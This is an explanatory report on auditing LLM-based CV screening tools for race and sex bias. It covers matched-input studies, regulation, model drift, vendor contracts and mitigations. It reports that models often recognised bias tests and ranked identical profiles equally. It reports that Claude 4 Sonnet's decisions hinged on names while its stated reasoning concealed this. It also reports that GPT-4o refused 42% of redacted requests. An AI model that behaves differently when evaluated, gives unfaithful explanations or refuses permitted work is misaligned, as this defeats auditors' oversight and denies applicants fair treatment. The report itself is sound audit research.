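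Choosing the signal takes some care because a name can suggest social class, age or foreign birth as well as sex and ethnicity. A test with only a few names may also measure reactions to those names rather than to the group. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group and added titles, pronouns, memberships and languages. They also checked whether models recognised the groups. Given the full profile, four models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white versions 8%. Finding no difference for a group is weak evidence that a model is unbiased if the model cannot recognise that group.

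An audit must also use the same CVs for every group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes how an extra test of different prompt wordings nearly led to a false finding. Black names appeared to lose about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but the groups' names had been attached to different applications. The effect vanished when the comparison used the same applications for every group.

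They also planted biases of known size in their data to check that their method would detect them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. An employer can run a similar check by removing a required qualification from some CVs. If the results barely change, the test is not sensitive enough to detect a subtle bias.

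Finally, more comparisons require a stricter threshold, which Arcuschin and colleagues used in their search for unstated biases. With 36 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84% even if the model is unbiased. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the figure of 9.3 would barely remain significant.

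### What the name tests have found

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest recent test of name bias, suggests that the direction of bias has changed. The study asked 14 models whether to call back invented candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of candidates, one with a white-sounding name and one with a Black-sounding name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. It called back only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The 13 later models either had no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points.

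The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, and ten of the twelve other models favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on either measure. Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first overcorrected the old bias and then became more neutral. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, the racial gaps of about 0.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer significant.

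A model that favours women's names can still reject women at a higher rate than men. Suppose the model in the running example gives women's names a 3-point advantage on identical CVs, but the real pass rates are 20% for women and 30% for men. Something else in the applications, or in how the tool scores them, must then be lowering women's pass rate by about 13 points relative to men's. The employer should look next at criteria such as unbroken employment. Replacing the names on the CVs would not narrow the gap and might widen it.

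Averages can also hide a lot of arbitrary treatment. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap in the study, 3.0 points, but changing the name altered its decision in 15% of pairs, and most of those changes cancelled out.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of instability in a setting close to the vendor's product. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of invented CVs. Each CV appeared under eight names that signalled different combinations of race and sex. Each summary's first three sentences described the applicant's experience, and the fourth assessed how well it suited the job. Two models then rated a sample of the applicants out of 10.

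When the judges saw only the assessment sentence, they did not meaningfully favour any group. But with a cut-off score of 6, the same CV passed under one name and failed under another about 9% or 10% of the time, depending on the judge. When they saw the full summary, this fell to 4.4% for both judges. Comparing pass rates alone would not reveal this instability.

The same study suggests a cheap check that needs no data on race or sex. When changing the name greatly altered an assessment's wording, running the model again with the same name also produced unusually large changes in wording in 72% to 88% of cases. An employer could therefore score every real CV twice and send those with unstable results to a recruiter. This would catch many of the applicants whose results might depend on their name, though it would not correct a steady bias against a group.

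### Signals that survive anonymisation

A CV can still signal a person's ethnicity and sex after the name is removed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs for real jobs in Singapore, none of which required a particular language or ethnicity. They then made 40 versions of each CV by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two sexes. A Malay version might mention the Malay language and volunteering at a mosque, and a male version might mention building computers.

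Models could identify the intended groups almost perfectly, inferring ethnicity mainly from languages and sex mainly from activities and hobbies. Across 18 models, the CVs associated with Chinese men did best. In direct comparisons with the unaltered CV, they ranked 1.3 on average among the eight groups, while the Indian versions ranked near the bottom, at about 6.6. When the models scored CVs separately, those associated with Malay women ranked lowest.

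A robotics club is relevant to some jobs, but that doesn't explain the whole pattern. The ranking of groups was similar across male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. When Tan and colleagues changed only the language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested this way. The markers were deliberately stereotypical, so the results measure how vulnerable the models are rather than how often real applicants lose out.

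When models were asked for a short rationale before the verdict, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups grew slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 when models scored CVs separately. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall direction was not statistically significant. So there is no good evidence that a rationale reduces bias, and only weak evidence that it increases it.

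Asking for a rationale can change the results in other ways. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that asking for reasons made older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. This is another reason to test with the same prompt used for real decisions.

### The November 2026 audit of deployment readiness

*Can AI Judge You?* tested the effect of names and whether the screening method responded to qualifications at all. It used four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, and 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India, with 20 runs per CV. Some CVs lacked up to three required qualifications, and others had extra ones.

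Removing three required qualifications from a CV lowered the average score out of 100 in at least 13 of the 14 jobs for every model. Yes-or-no decisions were much less sensitive, and Nemotron-3-Ultra became less likely to shortlist the weaker CV in only two of the 14 jobs. A bias test that looked only at this model's yes-or-no answers would probably find little, because those answers hardly responded to anything.

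The order of the CVs also mattered. When choosing between two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer that uses a model to compare candidates side by side should run every comparison in both orders.

The audit also compared Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes with other surnames and found no significant overall difference, though individual scores sometimes differed sharply. GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. A single pair may be noise, and some differences were in the opposite direction.

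In a parallel test with 400 first names common in the United States, three models showed no significant differences between groups, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. It gave the same surgeon's CV a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. The paper's introduction reports little or no bias in any model, which understates the bias in Nemotron-3-Ultra.

The cut-off score that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions also varied, from 53 to 73 out of 100. If the vendor switches models and the employer keeps the same cut-off, the tool may reject different people even when the new model is no more biased.

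### A test in lending and medical triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, credit applications and emergency medical cases. For each field, they gave 12 profiles names signalling sex and one of four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates at a time. They approved 56% of the credit applications and escalated 36% of the medical cases.

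None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the difference in callback rates between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than half a point. These results are encouraging for lenders and hospitals, but the evidence is limited. Names were the only signal of group membership, each field had only 12 profiles, and most runs had the models' reasoning switched off. The ranking tests for lending and triage were also too imprecise to rule out small penalties.

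The study also found that models can often recognise a bias test. When four copies of one profile differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time. When the models were asked afterwards what the request was for, their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. This fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among profiles of varying quality. Ties between identical profiles don't show how the models would treat applicants who are not identical. They also don't prove that the models were hiding a bias, because the models gave equal ranks when only a hobby differed too.

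Candidates gained 0.11 rank positions from being listed first. This was about twice the largest difference between groups, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish that listing order mattered more than group.

### Why the findings point in different directions

Studies disagree partly because they test models of different ages. A study of GPT-3.5 may find a bias in favour of white men, while the same test on a 2025 model finds the reverse. Many papers published in 2026 still test models that few vendors would now choose, so an employer should check which models a paper tested before relying on its main finding.

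The question put to the model also matters, because an audit of who gets an interview would miss a bias in pay. Gerszberg and colleagues found that their models were 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but that most recommended paying women less. Keita and colleagues had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The men's versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

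Their study also shows how much the choice of signal can affect the result. The women's versions used descriptions such as "empathetic" and the men's used ones such as "decisive". The researchers varied these words separately from the explicit gender markers (name, title and pronouns). Where the markers had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the pay gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. The same experiment therefore gives quite different figures for gender bias depending on whether one counts the whole gap or only the part due to the markers.

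Karvonen and Marks found that realistic details in a prompt can bring out biases that a bare prompt does not. Location also matters, because a model that treats white and Black American names alike may still prefer a CV that lists Mandarin to one that lists Tamil. These findings do not contradict one another, but none of them can replace a test of the employer's own tool.

### Why general benchmarks are a poor guide

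A vendor may offer a model's score on a general bias benchmark as evidence that its product is fair. Such benchmarks typically test a model's answers to standard questions for stereotypes. A model can learn to answer these questions well and still treat applicants unequally. Keita and colleagues cite a study that compared three tasks and found negligible bias in benchmark answers but the most pronounced bias in salary negotiation advice.

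Raman and colleagues argue that a benchmark can cover only tasks and groups its designers anticipated, and that a system may be fair in one use and harmful in another. A benchmark also leaves out everything the vendor and employer added, such as the software that scrambles the dates in two-column CVs, the instructions about employment gaps and the cut-off of 7. Any of these could disadvantage a group even if the model treated everyone alike.

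Matched-input tests share some of these weaknesses. Invented CVs are tidier than real ones, and changing only the name can produce an implausible applicant, such as a woman who captained a men's rugby team. Raman and colleagues point out that tests with artificial data mostly reveal problems in the model, while harms that come from how an organisation uses the model appear in real data. The employer can make the tests more realistic by running past applications for the same job, with names and other identifying details replaced, through the vendor's actual product.

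An employer can still use a benchmark score to rule out a model that does badly on it. The employer should also ask the vendor for matched-input results from the finished product, with the model version, the prompt, the number of pairs and the number of flips in each direction. It can then compare those results with its own applicants' pass rates.

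## What suppliers disclose, what deployers record, and how model changes outdate an audit

A vendor's matched-input results help the employer only while the product still works as it did during the test. The employer therefore needs to know which model the vendor tested, what has changed since, and what weaknesses the vendor knows about. Vendors must by law disclose some of this, and the employer has to get the rest by contract.

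### What the EU AI Act makes suppliers hand over

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. For the recruiting tool, these must state its purpose, its accuracy and the metric used, and any foreseeable circumstances in which it could threaten fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well it performs for specific groups, any means of explaining its outputs, and how to collect and read its logs. An employer could then check whether the tool scores older applicants less accurately, unless the vendor decides that including such figures is not appropriate for its product. Article 13 is in the postponed part of the act, so vendors have until December 2027 to comply.

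Article 53, which already applies, requires the company that trained the model to give vendors enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. This documentation must include the type and origin of the training data, but it need not describe how the company looked for bias in that data. That description belongs in separate documentation, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. A vendor could therefore receive everything Article 53 guarantees and still not know how the model treats women's CVs. The employer has no right to the documentation given to vendors, because the employer is not building anything on the model.

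### When changing the tool makes the employer its provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an employer takes on the vendor's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use. A modification is substantial if the vendor did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the act's requirements) and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.

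Moving the cut-off from 7 to 6 is almost certainly not substantial, because the vendor designed the product to let customers set it. Retraining the model on the employer's past hiring decisions probably is, since the vendor's figures for accuracy and group performance would no longer apply to the retrained model. Changes to the criteria are harder to classify. A new list of qualifications is ordinary use, but an instruction to predict which applicants will stay longest gives the tool a purpose the vendor may never have assessed.

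An employer that becomes the provider needs its own technical documentation, risk management and conformity assessment. The original supplier must cooperate and give reasonable technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. For example, an employer might write a prompt for screening job applicants with an office chatbot. If the chatbot's terms rule out high-risk uses, the employer takes on the provider's duties with no right to the documents it needs to perform them.

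### Colorado's developer documents

Colorado's requirements start in January. Besides the documentation described earlier, the Colorado General Assembly's act requires the vendor to supply instructions for monitoring and human review, and the information the employer reasonably needs for its letters to rejected applicants. If the vendor withholds any of that information, it must tell the employer. The act does not require the vendor to supply the information needed for a bias audit.

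The Colorado Department of Law's August draft required "midstream developers", vendors that build on other companies' models, to obtain the upstream documentation and pass it on. In the draft's example, a company that builds an application on third-party language models must obtain their documentation "to the extent possible". A model provider that doesn't know about the integration has no duty to write documentation, so there may be little to obtain.

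Under the draft, a developer "should" also include, as appropriate, instructions for determining the primary factors behind an output that influenced a specific decision, while the employer had to give the principal reasons accurately. This put the firmer duty on the wrong company, because the vendor is better placed to run the necessary tests. The draft was stricter about secrecy, allowing a vendor to withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information. The vendor had to cite its legal authority for withholding them and still convey enough information without revealing any trade secret. These provisions, too, may have changed in the November text.

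The act requires vendors to notify deployers of a "material update" within a reasonable time. This includes new model parameters or default settings that the vendor knows, or should know, are likely to affect the outputs materially. Release notes are enough if the vendor tells each customer about them. But if the model provider changes something without telling the vendor, the vendor may have nothing to report to deployers.

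### Parts that pass separately and discriminate together

Documenting and testing each part of a system does not establish that the whole is fair. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe a CV parser, a ranking model and a cut-off that each seem unbiased but discriminate in combination. They argue from existing research and legislation rather than measurements of a real system, but the running example can show how this might happen.

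Suppose the parser extracts job titles, employers and dates correctly from 98% of women's CVs and 98% of men's, but skips lines such as "parental leave, 2021–2023" because they don't describe a job. The vendor tests the ranking model on complete CVs under men's and women's names and finds no difference. The model deducts a point for an unexplained gap, but every gap in the test CVs is explained. The vendor also applies the cut-off of 7 to these CVs, and 30% of each group pass.

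Then 300 women and 300 men apply. If the model received their complete CVs, 90 from each group would reach the cut-off. But 30 of those women took parental leave and would score exactly 7. The parser drops their explanation, so the model deducts a point and they score 6. No men are affected, so 60 women and 90 men pass, an impact ratio of 0.67.

The cause of the gap in pass rates is harder to find than the gap itself. The employer sees the pass rates but not the parsed text, while the vendor sees the text but may not know the applicants' sex. If another company supplies the parser, that company sees neither the scores nor the cut-off. Either keeping the line about parental leave or ending the ranking model's deduction would close the gap, so the parser's supplier and the vendor can each truthfully blame the other's component.

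Sharma and Molamohammadi seem too pessimistic in saying that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. An employer that can submit test CVs can measure the combined result without understanding any of the parts. If the vendor also lets it edit the parsed text, it can restore the missing line for the 30 women and score each of them ten times, which takes 300 calls.

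They are more convincing about repairs, because the company with the legal duty to act often lacks the technical means. The employer is liable for the gap but cannot change the parser or the model. It can lower the cut-off to 6, which would readmit the 30 women along with everyone else who scored 6. The vendor could fix the parser, but this might change scores for all its other customers.

Mapping the whole process before testing the parts makes such combinations easier to spot. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) does this for a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation. Its maps show each place information is stored and each step that transforms it, whether by software or by a person, so an assessor can follow an error from one step to the next. For the payroll job, a map would show that the model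 receives only what the parser passes on.

### How much notice model providers give

Even a complete audit goes out of date when the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined the public documentation and terms of five model providers and of Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, as they stood on 29 October 2026. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes to it. The notice periods appear only in documentation, which the companies can edit at any time.

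| Company | Stated minimum notice for generally available models | What happened to the models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1 gets 3 months, with shutdown on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411 got 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still available |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash got 3.5 months; requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to 3.8 since 8 October 2026 |
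| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1 left its shared service on 14 May 2026 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice required by their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Facchini was the only person who classified the documents, and used a language model to help. Large customers may have negotiated better terms than the public ones.

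The same model identifier also does not guarantee the same behaviour. Some identifiers are aliases, which the company points at newer models over time. A vendor's "release 4.2" could therefore run on two different models in the same month. Four of the six companies also offer pinned identifiers for fixed versions. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that a pinned version will stay the same, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model.

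### The same model audited a year apart

Facchini also measured how well an audit's results hold up. Language models received a start-up's pitch and its founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Within each run, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names signalled two sexes and six origins, and half of the six universities were elite. Each of the 216 combinations went to the model 25 times, making 5,400 calls per run. The study made 46 runs, totalling 248,400 calls, on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18 to 19 October 2026.

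Of the four models audited in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini requested it by the same dated identifier and sent identical prompts. The results are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average amounts divided by the standard deviation. In 2025, founders from elite universities received €16,950 more on average than other founders. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so *d* was 0.47.

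| Effect on the amount invested (*d*) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman's name | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name* | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name* | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name* | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latin American name* | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name* | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
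| British university, compared with American | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

*Compared with white American names.

In a joint test, the nine effects differed between the two Septembers (F(9, 35) = 3.29, *p* = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 200 such comparisons.

It is much less certain which effects changed. If every call counts as a separate observation, four changes are significant after correction for nine comparisons: the smaller advantage for elite universities, the lost advantage for French names, and the smaller penalties for Chinese and British universities. But the 900 calls about French founders used only six names, and the results for those six may not hold for other French names. When Facchini analysed the results by name, no single change was significant after correction. The change for French names had the lowest corrected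 *p*-value, 0.131.

The October run helps to separate lasting change from ordinary variation. For four effects, including those of an elite university and French names, the change over the year was at least four times the change over the next five weeks. The advantage for women's names changed no more over the year than over those five weeks, and a further test ruled out a change of 0.20 or more. An employer that had audited this model only for sex would therefore have had no clear sign that its result was out of date.

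The cause of the change is unknown. OpenAI may have altered the infrastructure, filters or default settings, or replaced the model behind the identifier, and the outputs do not show which. The 2025 run did not record which model the server reported, and no billing record survives to confirm which one was used. Facchini also formed the hypothesis after collecting both sets of data, so the joint test is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

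### What a replacement model inherits

Most deployers will eventually have to move to a new model. Facchini compared each of the four 2025 models with its successor and found that the overall pattern of effects differed significantly in all four pairs. Only OpenAI's two models were run on the same day, so the differences in the other three pairs may partly reflect the year between runs. After correction for 36 comparisons, two individual changes remained significant. DeepSeek's newer model showed larger advantages for elite universities and for women than its predecessor did.

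The DeepSeek result shows that a fixed audit measure can miss a growing bias. The old model funded elite founders 6.8 percentage points more often than others, and the new one 33.5 points more often. But among founders who got money, the elite advantage in the amount received fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

Mistral's models show why an audit should record raw amounts as well as standardised ones. The standardised elite effect rose from 0.23 to 0.51, although the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The effect rose because the new model's amounts varied much less, with a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000.

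The elite effect did keep its direction. It favoured elite founders in all 16 runs on the original pitch, and in 33 of the 36 combinations when Facchini tried six models on six different pitches. An old audit is therefore a good guide to which effects to look for in a new model, but it predicts their size poorly. Elite education is not a protected characteristic, and Facchini does not call the advantage unfair, so the study is better evidence about how long audit measurements stay valid than about discrimination.

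Some effects changed within weeks. Between September and October 2026, the elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Claude Fable 5.1. It fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had varied between 0.27 and 0.42 within a single run of that model. Facchini retested each model only once and cannot tell whether Claude's change was real or noise. An auditor could reduce this uncertainty by spreading the calls over several days.

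### Contract terms worth asking for

The employer has the most influence over its vendor before it signs the contract. The most valuable term is the right to test the actual product by submitting CVs, to see the parsed text, and to bring in an outside auditor. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that New York City's audit law puts no duties on vendors, which can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

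The vendor should also agree to use a pinned identifier where one exists. For every score, it should log the identifier it requested, the model name the server returned, and, if the provider supplies one, the server's fingerprint (a code that changes when the provider's configuration does). These logs will not catch every change, because Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while the returned name stayed the same.

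A useful change clause would require the vendor to forward any retirement or redirect notice within five working days and to run the old and new models side by side for 30 days. The employer could then test both on the same date, which Facchini could do for only one pair. This is feasible with three months' notice but not with three days'. A vendor cannot promise more stability than its own supplier offers, so the employer should also ask to see the supplier's terms. From December 2027, Article 25 will require the vendor to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the act, but Facchini reads the act as setting no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

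The contract needs deadlines for the vendor to answer the employer's questions, because the employer has deadlines of its own. Colorado gives the employer 30 days for the letter and 15 for further information, so a vendor that takes three weeks to reply would make it miss the shorter deadline. The October draft would also have given the employer 15 days to list every third party holding relevant data that the employer did not hold itself. Crenshaw asked the state to limit this list to the company that supplied the data directly and to allow 45 days.

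The contract should name who repairs each part, how quickly and at whose expense. In the parental-leave example, it could give the vendor two weeks to restore the missing lines and rescore everyone affected, even if another company wrote the parser. The employer also needs the right to stop using the scores in the meantime without paying a penalty.

Colorado limits the use of indemnities by banning companies from shifting liability for their own discriminatory acts. As an exception, a clause that makes the employer cover the vendor's losses can stand if the vendor met its documentation duties and the employer used the tool in a way the vendor never intended, marketed or contracted for. The employer should therefore have the contract list automatic rejection below a cut-off as an intended use. The act still allows both companies to insure themselves.

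### When to audit again

Matching the test to the change makes more sense than relying on an annual audit, which can miss changes for months, or running a full audit after every minor update, which would waste money.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The provider announces a retirement or redirect | Matched-input test on the old and new models before switching |
| The returned model name or fingerprint changes | A fixed set of test CVs, then a full audit if the results have moved |
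| The vendor changes the parser or its instructions | Matched-input test through the whole product, and a check of the parsed text |
| The employer changes the criteria | Matched-input test, and pass rates on past applications |
| The employer changes the cut-off | Pass rates, recalculated from stored scores |
| The mix of applicants changes | Pass rates by group |

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend auditing at least once a quarter as well. A cheaper option is a small monthly check, which can also catch changes that nobody announced. Suppose the employer keeps 150 CVs, each in a woman's and a man's version, and scores every version ten times. This takes 3,000 calls. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 points, the standard error of a change in the gap between the women's and men's averages is

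√(4σ² / (150 × 10)) = √(1/1500) ≈ 0.026 points

The 4 appears because the calculation uses four averages, two on each date. With twelve checks a year, an alarm set at two standard errors would go off by chance in more than 40% of years. At three standard errors, or about 0.08 points, this falls to about 3%. The check covers only those 150 CVs and has the same weakness as Facchini's six French names, so an alarm is a reason to run a full audit but doesn't establish bias.

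### A record of one decision and one audit

None of this can be done later without records. If the employer rejects the payroll applicant on 5 January 2027, her file might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Rejected before interview on 5 January 2027; letter sent on 12 January |
| Original application | Two-column CV, as uploaded |
| Text the model received | Parsed CV, showing seven months of payroll experience |
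| Product | Release 4.2, parser 1.8 |
| Model | Identifier requested, model name returned, fingerprint |
| Prompt and settings | Vendor's instructions, employer's criteria, randomness setting |
| Output | Score of 6, with any reasoning the provider returned |
| Rule applied | Reject below 7; nobody read the CV |
| Test of the stated reason | 7 or higher in 12 of 100 runs, and in 81 of 100 with 24 months of experience |
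| Later review | Reviewer, date, evidence considered, result and reasons |

If the applicant replies that she has three years of experience, the employer can compare the first CV with the second and find the parser's mistake in a minute. If the vendor refuses to disclose its instructions, it could store them itself and give the employer a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text.

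According to Crenshaw, the October draft presumed that a score had influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the score and the outcome agreed with it. Records of the 150 applicants whose CVs the recruiter read could also help rebut this presumption, if they were made at the time and show that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. A note written a year later would carry much less weight.

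The audit needs its own record.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates and scope | 18 to 22 January 2027; 600 applicants for the payroll job |
| System tested | Release 4.2, parser 1.8, model name and fingerprint, criteria, cut-off of 7 |
| Real outcomes | 60 of 300 women and 90 of 300 men passed; ratio 0.67, z = 2.83 |
| Matched-input test | 1,000 pairs; only the man passed in 60, only the woman in 30 |
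| Cause found | Parser omits parental leave; the model deducts a point for the gap |
| Action | Vendor to correct the parser by 5 February; recruiter reads all CVs scoring 6 until then |
| Next audit | At the next listed event, or by 22 January 2028 |

Colorado's act requires the employer to keep, for at least three years after the decision (here, until 5 January 2030), the records it needs to demonstrate compliance. California requires four years, so the employer would have to keep records on applicants there for a year longer. Federal rules generally require American employers to keep application records for one year, or until the case ends if someone files a discrimination charge. Under the AI Act, deployers will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is too short to compare one annual audit with the next. In the EU, the employer must also delete any ethnicity or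 health data it collected for the audit once it has corrected the bias, so it should save the totals separately.

In Colorado, the vendor must keep a record for three years after creating it, while the employer must keep its records for three years after the decision. The vendor could delete its January 2027 changelog in January 2030. If the employer were still using that release in December 2028, it would need records for those decisions until December 2031. The employer should download the vendor's changelogs and notices as they appear.

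## What a deployer can do to reduce bias

The best repair removes the cause of the bias. In the payroll audit, that would mean restoring the parser's missing line about parental leave. But audits often find a gap without such a clear cause, and the employer then has to try more general measures. Most of these require access only to the tool's inputs and outputs, but fine-tuning a model or editing its activations usually requires access to its weights.

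### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest measure is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore race, sex and age. This worked well in early tests with simple prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still works when the prompt resembles a real employer's.

Researchers took 111 real CVs from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring, and the researchers averaged the results across the four. When the prompt gave no details about the company or the job's location, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open-weight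 models. When the researchers added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose to 11 points. Three leading hosted models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Having the hosted models write brief reasoning first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest average gap was 12 points, and some individual instructions left gaps of up to 15. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from the company's description.

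The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no justification that mentioned race or sex. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 of the CVs depended on the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned this. For one CV, the model described military IT experience as transferable under the name Tamika Williams and as a weakness under the name Todd Baker.

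A more recent test in Japanese also found that instructions did little. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, give 60 CVs a score out of 10 under men's and women's names. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard name and gender reduced this gap by about 0.02 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. They tried only one wording, so another might do better.

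An instruction can also change decisions in ways the employer did not intend. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers under instructions with their answers when they had no information about race or gender. The instructions partly reduced the bias but moved the answers further from the ones the models gave without that information. Both models tested gave more "yes" answers when told to ignore race and gender.

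Giving the model a fair-minded role does not reliably reduce bias. In the salary study by Keita and colleagues, one prompt gave the model the role of a "senior expert" who had formal fairness training and used standardised frameworks. The pay gap between men's and women's versions was larger than with the ordinary recruiter role in some models and smaller in others.

### Removing names and other clues

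An employer can stop a model from reacting to applicants' names by removing them before the model receives the applications. When Hoffstedde and colleagues used software to replace every name with a placeholder, the advantage for women almost disappeared. This was inevitable because the two versions of each CV had become identical. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests containing the placeholder. An employer should therefore check that every redacted application still gets a score, in case the product treats a refusal as a rejection.

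Other clues remain after redaction. Karvonen and Marks removed names from the CVs and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. In this test and another with a highly selective employer, gaps reached 7.6 points. Tan and colleagues found in Singapore that languages and hobbies can have a similar effect. Deleting every such clue would also remove information the employer needs, such as dates, which indicate experience as well as age.

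Redaction also leaves neutral rules in place, such as the deduction for parental leave.

The wording of a job advertisement can also affect a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that assertive or cooperative vocabulary changed models' gender bias, and that inclusive or culturally coded language changed their racial bias. The effect depended on an explicit label stating the candidate's group, so it may be weaker for ordinary CVs. An employer can easily test two versions of its advertisement before publishing one.

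### Asking narrower questions

The employer could ask the model whether the CV shows each required qualification, then apply its own rule to the answers, instead of asking for an overall score. *Can AI Judge You?* tested such a checklist with four models, which marked each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably detected added qualifications. They were much worse at detecting that a required one was missing, with rates from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

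A recruiter can at least compare a checklist answer with the CV. An overall verdict is harder to check and may hide more. MiniMax-M3 shortlisted a software engineer's CV every time, even when the CV lacked three required qualifications and the model's average score for it had fallen from 72.0 to 59.5.

A checklist can still discriminate if its items do. An item such as "No gap in employment longer than six months" would bring back the original problem, though anyone could see and challenge it. The employer can also limit what the tool decides. It might use scores only to choose which CVs a recruiter reads first, or use the tool for screening but not for salaries, since a model can favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less.

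### Choosing another model

Some models have much smaller gaps than others. For example, Gao and colleagues found no significant gap by race or sex in GPT-5.4 mini. But their prompt was short and didn't describe the company's culture, the kind of detail that exposed bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests. The employer should therefore compare models inside the actual product.

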